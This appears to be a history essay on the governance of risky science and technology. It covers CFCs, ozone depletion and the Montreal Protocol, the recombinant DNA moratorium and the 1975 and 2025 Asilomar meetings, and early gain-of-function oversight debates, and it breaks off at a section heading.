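Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. CFCs get there because nothing lower down removes them. They don't dissolve in rain or react with other gases, so over several years the winds carry them up to where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

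Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom and can start again. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound such as hydrogen chloride. A few parts of chlorine per billion parts of air are therefore enough to deplete the ozone layer.

The process goes much further over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride and other stable compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into atoms, which can destroy nearly all the ozone at some heights within weeks.

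Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on ozone, said in his Nobel lecture that a bromine atom is almost a hundred times as destructive to ozone as a chlorine atom. He thought that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to explain it. The world avoided this by luck, since manufacturers had chosen chlorine for reasons unrelated to ozone.

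### The warning of 1974

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, and in 1973 he wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard". Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, noticed that the air seemed to contain roughly all the CFC-11 that industry had ever made, and wondered what would happen to it. He and Mario Molina, a young researcher in his laboratory, looked for any process in the lower atmosphere that would remove CFCs quickly and found none. Laboratory work had already shown how ultraviolet light breaks up such molecules and how fast chlorine attacks ozone. Chemists also had models of the stratosphere, because they had been debating whether exhaust from supersonic airliners would harm it.

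Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs in *Nature* in June 1974. Later that year, before anyone had measured any ozone loss, they estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy 7 to 13 per cent of the world's ozone if production continued at its current rate.

Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays before their government acted. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate on a reasonable expectation of harm to the stratosphere, without waiting for proof. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The ban came four years after the early warning, compared with 51 years for leaded petrol. The comparison is a little unfair, since butane or a simple pump could replace CFCs in a spray can at low cost. The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioning, foam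 or solvents, where CFCs were harder to replace. The European Community asked only for a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use.

Progress then stopped, partly because the science was unsettled. As chemists remeasured the reaction rates, the US National Academy of Sciences raised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 7 per cent in 1976 to 16 per cent in 1979, then lowered it to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, dropped plans for wider limits, and DuPont had largely given up its search for substitutes. World production of the two main CFCs fell by about a fifth between 1974 and 1982 and then began to rise. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation on the ozone layer but did not limit CFCs.

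### The ozone hole

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. (A hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.) A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had presented low readings from another Antarctic station the year before, but few people noticed. NASA's satellite had also recorded the loss, but its software marked very low values as possible errors, and the agency's scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out.

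No model had predicted the ozone hole. The models showed a loss of a few per cent spread over the whole world and most of a century, mainly about 40 kilometres up, whereas the hole had opened within a decade, over Antarctica and much lower down. Modellers had included reactions between gases but not those on the surface of cloud particles. Molina and Rowland had been right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but they and everyone after them had misjudged where the damage would appear first, and how fast.

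Scientists foresaw the loss of ozone less accurately than people usually assume. By 1984, better measurements had lowered the official forecast of ozone loss, just as the actual loss was becoming severe. Governments that waited for the models' predictions to settle would have based their decisions on a wrong forecast.

### How much the treaty rested on prediction

On 16 September 1987, in Montreal, governments agreed to freeze consumption of five CFCs and then halve it by 1998. Scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some blamed CFCs, while others favoured winds or the solar cycle. That month, a research team was flying aircraft through the hole from southern Chile. Two weeks after the signing, the team announced its first results, which pointed firmly to chlorine.

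Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote afterwards that the ozone hole played no direct part in the talks. The case for action rested on forecasts of global ozone loss and on measurements showing that the amount of CFCs in the air had nearly doubled in ten years. The Environmental Protection Agency predicted that, without controls, Americans alive then or born by 2075 would suffer more than 150 million extra cases of skin cancer and over three million deaths. The political scientist Karen Litfin argues instead that the hole changed the negotiations even though delegates did not discuss it, because people had now seen a large and sudden loss. Her view fits the dates better, since the news about ozone changed much more than the forecasts did between March 1985, when governments could not agree on any limit, and September 1987, when they agreed to cut CFCs by half.

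Observed damage certainly prompted the tighter controls that followed. In March 1988, a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone was also declining over the populated northern hemisphere. In 1990, governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production altogether.

Halving emissions would not have stopped CFCs from building up in the air. In the late 1980s the air held roughly 9 million tonnes of CFC-12, the most common CFC, which lasts about a hundred years on average. Sunlight was therefore destroying about 90,000 tonnes a year, while people were releasing more than 400,000. They had to cut emissions by almost four-fifths just to stop the total from rising. The treaty that governments first agreed to, based on predictions, would therefore only have slowed the damage. They later strengthened it in response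 to observations, so that it could end the damage.

### How the treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol, as the 1987 agreement is known, controls what it calls consumption:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Governments could check production and trade much more easily than leaks from millions of refrigerators. They weighted each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A country could then choose which CFCs to give up first, as long as its weighted total stayed under the limit.

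CFCs were easier to regulate because they had few producers. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and the United States and Western Europe together made most of them. As with lead additives, regulators could control the chemicals where they were made.

The Protocol also required members to stop buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later to stop selling to them. The economist Scott Barrett considers this the cleverest part of the design. A country normally benefits from staying out of an environmental treaty, because it gets the cleaner air without paying for it. Under these rules, each new member left non-members with fewer trading partners, until staying out cost more than joining. Every country eventually joined, as Barrett's theory predicts, so members seldom had to carry out the threat to restrict trade. That makes it hard to tell how much of the result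 the threat explains.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a Multilateral Fund that paid the additional cost of switching. China and India had refused to join without such a fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and their refrigerator markets were growing so fast that the treaty could have failed without them. The Fund is now under some strain. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–29. In November 2026 governments settled on $695 million, including $335 million in unspent money carried over. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, calls this adequate, though it is little more than half the lower estimate.

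The last important feature is a fixed timetable for revision. At least every four years, panels of scientists and engineers report on the state of the ozone layer and the available substitutes, and governments reconsider the limits. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from NOAA, the US government's oceanic and atmospheric agency, describes the latest round, which involves hundreds of experts. Authors submitted second drafts in January 2026, outside reviewers read them in the spring, and the panel met in Geneva in July. Governments can also tighten the schedule for a listed chemical without a new round of ratification, which they need only to add a chemical.

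| Meeting | Main change for industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFCs by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs by 1996; first limits on HCFCs, their temporary substitutes |
| Montreal, 2007 | End almost all HCFCs by 2020 |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFCs, the next substitutes, by 85 per cent by 2036 |

The negotiators of 1987 set the wrong limit, but they had also arranged to meet again, which comes close to what David Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision.

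### Whether industry decided it

Many people believe the treaty succeeded because DuPont wanted it. In this view, the company had substitutes ready, expected to earn more from them than from CFCs, and welcomed a ban that would force its customers to switch. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe made a careful version of this argument in a 1997 article, *There's Money in the Air*.

The order of events does not fit easily with a simple account of why DuPont changed its position. The company fought regulation for more than ten years. In September 1986 an American industry alliance accepted an international limit on the growth of CFCs, and DuPont supported it. By then a lawsuit was pressing the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate again, and American companies had already lost the spray-can market that European ones still had, so they had good reason to prefer a rule that also bound their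 competitors. But a limit on growth was much weaker than the halving agreed at Montreal. On 4 March 1988, almost six months after the Montreal meeting, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The scientists' panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Substitutes for CFCs were not yet ready. Chemists knew of HFC-134a, which later replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and cars, but it cost several times as much, and nobody had finished testing its toxicity or built a full-scale plant. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have alternatives in about five years if the market justified them, which in practice meant if governments restricted CFCs. European producers opposed deep cuts throughout, but the European Community agreed to them anyway.

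Companies also replaced most CFCs with something other than another fluorocarbon. Electronics companies had used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards and thought it irreplaceable. AT&T found a solvent derived from plant oils, and the Canadian company Northern Telecom saved money by learning to solder in a way that left nothing to clean. In a 2003 history of the ozone negotiations, Edward Parson gives much of the credit to the treaty's technical panels, where the companies' engineers worked out together how much they could cut CFC use. DuPont's change of mind in 1988 surely made the total ban easier, but it came after a treaty and a scientific finding, so it is a poor explanation for either.

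### What the treaty achieved

Factories made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1980s. Production for the uses that the treaty controls is now close to zero, and the Ozone Secretariat says that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of all ozone-depleting substances. The control lag was four years from the early warning to the first binding national rule. Effective control took about 22 more years, if it began around 2000, when the amount of these chemicals over Antarctica peaked.

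The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites projections from the 2022 scientific assessment. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment, due at the end of the year, may revise these dates. The delay is mostly due to how long CFCs stay in the air. Even if nobody had released any CFC-12 after 2000, about half of what was in the air then would still be there in 2066 (e^(−66/100) ≈ 0.52).

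The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend, because weather affects it so much. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). A year later, an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh largest hole in 48 years of records, averaging 25 million square kilometres. According to Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels (quoted in NOAA, 2026).

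Newman and colleagues published the best-known estimate of a world without the treaty in 2009. They assumed that production would grow by 3 per cent a year. In their model, 17 per cent of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, and sunburn-causing radiation in northern summers more than doubled. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, so the world would have warmed more. The treaty's original controls will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, according to estimates reported by IISD, a Canadian research institute.

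The 67 per cent figure is an upper limit on what the treaty achieved. It comes from a model in which production grows by 3 per cent a year, reaching about ten times the 1986 level in 2065, and governments never respond to the growing danger. More likely, they would have acted later, perhaps in the 1990s, after a good deal more damage. The treaty's benefit is the damage avoided by acting in 1987 instead. Nobody can calculate that with much confidence, but it is probably very large, since the CFCs released each year last for decades.

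### The illegal CFC-11

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which had been popular for blowing foam insulation. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that somebody was apparently still doing so. They worked it out from a balance:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed in the stratosphere

The amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but since 2012 it had been falling only about half as fast as before, which implied roughly 13,000 tonnes a year of extra emissions. The estimate of total emissions depends on how long CFC-11 lasts in the atmosphere, which scientists know only approximately, but an error in that lifetime would not make emissions appear to jump in a particular year.

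Within weeks the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found foam companies in China whose staff openly said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 a second team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace between 40 and 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected foam makers, destroyed illegal production equipment and tightened its control of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material. By 2019 global emissions had fallen by about a quarter from their recent average, to roughly their level before the rise.

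Within three years, *Nature* published both the discovery and the confirmation that emissions had fallen. That was quick, and the treaty's members achieved the reduction without penalizing China. But the illegal production had gone on for about six years, and its source was unusually easy to find because two stations happened to lie downwind. Nobody has fully explained the rest of the increase. In November 2026 governments discussed new stations for poorly covered regions, mostly in the global South, but failed to agree on who would run them and on what terms.

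The lasting damage is probably small. Simulations in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* suggest that recovery will be delayed by about two years if most of the gas went into foam, which will leak it for decades, and by less if the gas escaped at once.

Some legal emissions could matter more. The treaty does not cover dichloromethane, a common solvent, because it breaks down within months and negotiators assumed that little would reach the stratosphere. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* estimates that emissions continuing at their 2019 level could delay Antarctic recovery by about five years. The treaty also exempts feedstocks, ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products, on the assumption that hardly any escapes, but more escapes than people expected. Down To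 Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstocks and space debris together could set recovery back by up to a decade. Governments put off a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone, so they were the obvious long-term replacement for CFCs. But they are also greenhouse gases, and a tonne of HFC-134a warms the planet well over a thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century. Chemists knew about this warming effect before the switch, whereas Midgley could not have known what CFCs would do. The choice was still defensible, because CFC-12 destroys ozone and warms the planet about seven times as much as HFC-134a.

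By 2016, HFC consumption was rising by 10 to 15 per cent a year, partly because more people were buying air conditioners, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Emissions were on course to almost triple between 2020 and 2050. After seven years of negotiation, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to bring HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, although it was a treaty about ozone. Its methods suited HFCs because they came from the same industry and substitutes existed for many uses. Richer countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045.

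So far 175 of the Protocol's 198 members have ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat expects the cuts to avoid about 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

These figures rely on what countries report, and for at least one gas, HFC-23, scientists find much more in the atmosphere than reported emissions can explain. HFC-23 is a by-product of making another refrigerant and is among the most potent greenhouse gases that the treaty covers. When governments returned to Kigali in November 2026, they asked the scientific panel for further analysis and encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily.

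## Scientists restraining their own research: recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists warned about experiments of their own and asked scientists everywhere to join them in stopping. A month earlier, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned about CFCs, a product that other people made. The biologists' experiments involved recombinant DNA, DNA that people have joined together from different sources, often different species. Recombinant DNA had not made anyone ill, and the biologists did not know whether it could.

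### The technique and the fears

Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, outside their main chromosome. In a typical experiment, a biologist extracts a plasmid and cuts it with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at a particular sequence. She then uses the same enzyme to cut DNA from another organism, such as a frog. Some of these enzymes leave matching single strands at the cut ends, so a piece of frog DNA can stick to the opened plasmid and close the loop. She puts the plasmid back into a bacterium, where it multiplies whenever the cell divides. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), the foreign DNA makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's total.

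The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with more dangerous bacteria. Biologists worried that it might pick up antibiotic resistance, the ability to make a toxin, or genes from a tumour virus, and then spread from person to person. The British biologist Sydney Brenner compared the technique with driving and warned that in biology "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious" (quoted in Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

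### From a telephone call to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a student in his laboratory, described the plan while taking a course at Cold Spring Harbor, a research centre near New York. In June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that the virus's tumour genes might end up in a bacterium that lives in people.

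Accounts differ on whether Berg meant to put them there. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) treats it as part of the plan, while the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes Berg as worried only about an accident. Berg consulted other scientists, found that some shared Pollack's unease, and decided that autumn not to go ahead with that step.

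Berg also organised a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973. The experts there found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people, and the several million people who had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 showed no change in cancer rates. The matter might have ended there if the technique had stayed difficult, but Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, both working in California, soon found a much easier way to splice genes into plasmids. When Boyer described it at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, somebody called out that they could now combine any DNA.

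On the last morning of that conference, the participants discussed the hazards for about half an hour and voted to alert the US National Academy of Sciences. The two chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the problem. A version of their letter appeared in *Science* in September and was the early warning in this case.

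The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues for a day in April 1974. In the resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

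The signers had no authority over anyone, but as far as historians know, every laboratory complied. An earlier attempt at self-restraint had gone worse. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing discoveries about nuclear fission. Some refused because they wanted the credit, and when journals later began withholding papers, Soviet physicists noticed the silence and concluded that a bomb must be possible. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes both cases. The biologists had the advantage of not trying to keep a secret from an enemy.

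### The Asilomar meeting

Around 150 molecular biologists, about 60 of them from outside the United States, met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Sixteen journalists attended after promising to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

Few of the biologists had been trained to handle dangerous germs. When one working group proposed strict rules, Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on epidemics of gut infections, asked for a show of hands from members who had experience with the organisms that cause such infections. They sheepishly admitted they had too little. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without such rules. Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

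On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable if their work injured someone. One lawyer added that the US Secretary of Labor might end up writing the rules. According to Fredrickson, this strengthened the participants' resolve to settle the matter themselves. The organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement, and the participants accepted it by a show of hands shortly before lunch the next day. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen.

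### Matching containment to the hazard

The participants could not agree on how dangerous the work was, but they agreed that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment "as closely as possible" (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). They described four levels of precaution and provisionally assigned experiments to them. They thought a few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous organisms, should not go ahead for the time being.

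NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed and somewhat stricter guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976. For each class of experiment, the guidelines required a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary practice in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air |
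| P3 | A whole laboratory under negative pressure, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, airlocks, and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which seldom colonises the gut |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, of which about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that has also passed safety tests in animals |

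Brenner had promoted biological containment at Asilomar, and it was the most original part of the scheme. Its effect is easy to estimate:

expected survivors = bacteria released × share that survive outside

A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so spilling that much of an EK2 strain should leave about ten survivors, and spilling ten litres should leave about 100,000. Researchers therefore still needed to handle weakened strains carefully and take extra precautions with large batches. The Asilomar statement advised against batches of more than ten litres if the bacteria could make something harmful.

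The two scales also gave biologists a reason to develop safer organisms, because a weaker strain could let them use a less elaborate laboratory. When new evidence arrived, NIH could move a class of experiments to a lower level without redesigning the system. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH then proposed looser rules, sent them to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. In December 1978 it lowered the requirements for most experiments and exempted some.

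Eighteen months is not especially fast, but after that NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. According to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), most recombinant DNA experiments were free of regulation by 1995, and some good high schools taught them.

The first binding rule, a set of guidelines, came three years after the early warning of 1973. The guidelines were not law. Federal agencies could enforce them on researchers they funded but not on private companies (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

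### Who should decide

During the Asilomar meeting, a group called Science for the People circulated a letter whose signatories included bacterial geneticists. The signatories argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the technique wisely on their own, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants at the meeting did not formally discuss the letter.

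Later critics have made much the same complaint. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, cite the scholar Ben Hurlbut's view that the public should help decide what a technology is for, not only the people who stand to gain from it. There was reason to be suspicious of the process, since Berg chose the final list of participants, and the organisers hoped to avoid a vote and edited the statement after the vote was held. Several of the scientists also noticed that people tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that Pollack said he would probably have explained away his own concerns if they had threatened his work.

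The public did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On the evening NIH issued its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a hearing on the research. The city council then called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at the two universities and appointed a board to study the question. The board's members, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand, included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil.

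The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony, probably more than the scientists at Asilomar spent in session. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions, including a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. The council agreed the following month. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, which Issues in Science and Technology attributes partly to the trust this process built. The city's two leading universities must have helped too.

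The board's decision weakens the charge that the scientists wrote lenient rules for their own benefit, since people with no stake in the research accepted most of them. It also undermines the scientists' fear that outsiders would ban the work. But it does not answer Hurlbut's complaint, because the council, like the organisers of Asilomar, had asked about safety, not about what the technology should be for.

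### What the meeting left out

The organisers kept weapons off the agenda. The problem seemed solved because most governments had recently signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union had just begun a large secret weapons programme. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. One working group still warned about military uses and recommended a treaty against them.

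The organizers also deliberately left out ethics. Berg and Singer explain that the meeting was short and that altering human genes seemed too speculative to discuss. Ecology got somewhat more attention. The Asilomar statement mentions ecological disruption, and the 1976 guidelines forbade releasing recombinant organisms into the environment. But the scientists were thinking about accidental escapes from laboratories. American farmers now deliberately spread engineered nitrogen-fixing bacteria over millions of acres, and rules for containing organisms in laboratories don't help decide whether they should.

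Money came closest to causing trouble. Stanford and the University of California had quietly applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in 1974. Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb thinks that if the participants or the journalists had known, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

### Foresight, false alarm or luck

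The biologists at Asilomar had identified a way in which recombinant DNA might cause harm, and further research showed that the harm was much less likely than they had feared. Many people remember the meeting as a triumph of foresight, which is generous. Berg and Singer concede that the people who saw no risk in 1975 turned out to be right. The rules did have the useful side effect of forcing many biochemists entering the field to learn safer habits, which would have been worth doing anyway. These biochemists had been treating viruses as ordinary chemicals and sucking up cultures through a tube by mouth.

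The central fear, that ordinary gene splicing would turn K-12 into a dangerous germ, was a false alarm. It seems to meet Hansen and Tickner's definition at least as well as the four cases they accepted. NIH-funded scientists tried a version of the experiment people had feared, putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. This does not show that every use of the technique is safe. Giving a toxin gene to a contagious microbe, for example, would not be.

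The alarm delayed some research. The moratorium lasted seven months and covered only certain experiments, but strict rules continued for almost four more years. In 1978 a Harvard group that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England to find suitable containment. Rivals working with the company Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the gene from chemicals, and got bacteria to make human insulin first. When a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he would speak out again, he said he didn't know, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

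He had less reason for regret than this suggests. Like the swine flu programme, the precautions could be sensible even though the alarm was false. They only delayed some experiments, while the possible harm included a new infectious disease. Scientists had done millions of experiments without incident by 1995, but very few by 1974, and Grace found no strong argument for safety that they clearly should have seen at the time.

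Luck mattered more to the decision to resume. The signers of the 1974 letter had wanted to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. In February 1975 there was hardly any new evidence about the hazards, and most of the weakened bacteria had not yet been developed. The participants partly allowed for this by requiring such bacteria for the riskier experiments, which therefore had to wait. But Grace reports that the "safe" strains later proved hardier than their designers had believed.

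She also points out that such precautions work much better against moderate dangers than extreme ones. Suppose that organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the procedures prevent half the stomach aches. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, the procedures delay that by about a month. The Asilomar rules were a sensible response to a moderate danger. It is doubtful that the participants would have given up most of their field if they had suspected an extreme one, since some believed on principle that nobody should restrict science.

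### Why restraint was possible

Clark (2025) writes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a handful of laboratories could do this work in 1975. Their leaders knew one another, and many of the most eminent had signed the 1974 letter, so a biologist who ignored it would have stood out. NIH paid for most of the research in the United States and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the later guidelines. Any profitable products were still years away. The sacrifice was also limited, since the letter named particular experiments and promised a meeting within months.

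Commercial pressure is probably the most important of these conditions for a moratorium, but companies still followed rules once they existed. By 1983, 51 companies had voluntarily registered safety committees with NIH, and several had asked its permission to produce insulin and other proteins on a large scale. Grace thinks that companies followed the guidelines more strictly than most universities did, because they had more money for safety and strong incentives to comply. It would have been much harder to persuade them to stop work when a competitor might be about to win the market.

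In 2000 several of the original organisers returned to Asilomar with philosophers, lawyers and officials to reassess the model. They concluded that it no longer worked, because opinions about biotechnology had become polarised and too many scientists had financial interests in the field. People have still held similar meetings since then, on subjects from human gene editing to AI.

### The 2025 summit

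More than 300 people from six continents came to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers tried to correct the omissions of the original meeting. They invited social scientists, activists, Indigenous people and a large group of young researchers, and put biological weapons, environmental release and public involvement on the programme, along with AI and synthetic cells.

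Participants spent three months drafting documents called "entreaties" rather than trying to reach a single agreement, and the organisers published any that at least 10 per cent of attendees endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* records that twenty-seven passed. An entreaty could therefore be published with the support of about thirty people, whereas in 1975 only four or five out of about 150 voted against the whole statement. Cobb, who attended, defends the entreaties as beginnings rather than conclusions. That is fair, but a funding agency looking for rules to adopt would struggle to tell from the endorsements which proposals most biologists would accept. The two entreaties on using genetic engineering in conservation mainly set out the arguments on each side.

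Much of the difficulty arose because the subject had grown from one technique in a few laboratories to a worldwide industry. Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) quotes Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, who found it hard to imagine another meeting like the original now that the tools are cheap and widespread. One working group discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect people from its training data, but within a month of publication a user had added those data and posted the altered model online.

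Although the programme was broad, the participants hardly discussed gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger properties and in some cases makes viruses more dangerous. The organisers had specifically raised the topic, which has caused some of the most bitter disputes in biology.

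## Standing oversight of dangerous research: gain-of-function and mirror life

The US government has been trying since 2012 to regulate gain-of-function research, a subject that biologists avoided at Asilomar in 2025. In the broad sense, the term includes routine work such as engineering a bacterium to make human insulin. The dispute is about the small share of experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily, infect new species or cause worse disease. The recombinant DNA rules were relaxed within a few years because the feared harm turned out to be unlikely. But some gain-of-function experiments are meant to produce the dangerous property, so somebody has to judge each new proposal.

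### Why virologists do it and why others object

Virologists hope to learn how viruses evolve so they can predict dangerous changes and prepare vaccines and other defences, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains. If a bird virus needs only a few changes to spread between people, health agencies want to know which ones to look for. Opponents fear that an enhanced virus could escape, or that somebody could use the published results to make a weapon. They also doubt the benefit, since knowing that a virus could evolve in a particular way does not show that it will.

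In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for tighter rules, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, tried to estimate the danger:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of starting a pandemic × deaths in that pandemic

One estimate, based on past infections among laboratory staff, put the chance of a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that one high-containment laboratory did gain-of-function research. Even the lower figure, combined with a pandemic that killed 20 million people, gives 2,000 expected deaths a year. The upper estimate was 1.4 million. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose team did some of the disputed work, replied that the estimate left out the extra precautions in laboratories like his. He calculated that a pandemic would start less than once in a billion years.

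The two sides therefore disagree by a factor of at least 100,000, and no record of accidents is long enough to show which is right. Fouchier seems too confident in his figure, because a careless laboratory may neglect several precautions at once. The 1977 influenza pandemic is another reason for doubt, since its virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950 and probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, though not from gain-of-function work.

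### From bird flu to the 2024 policy

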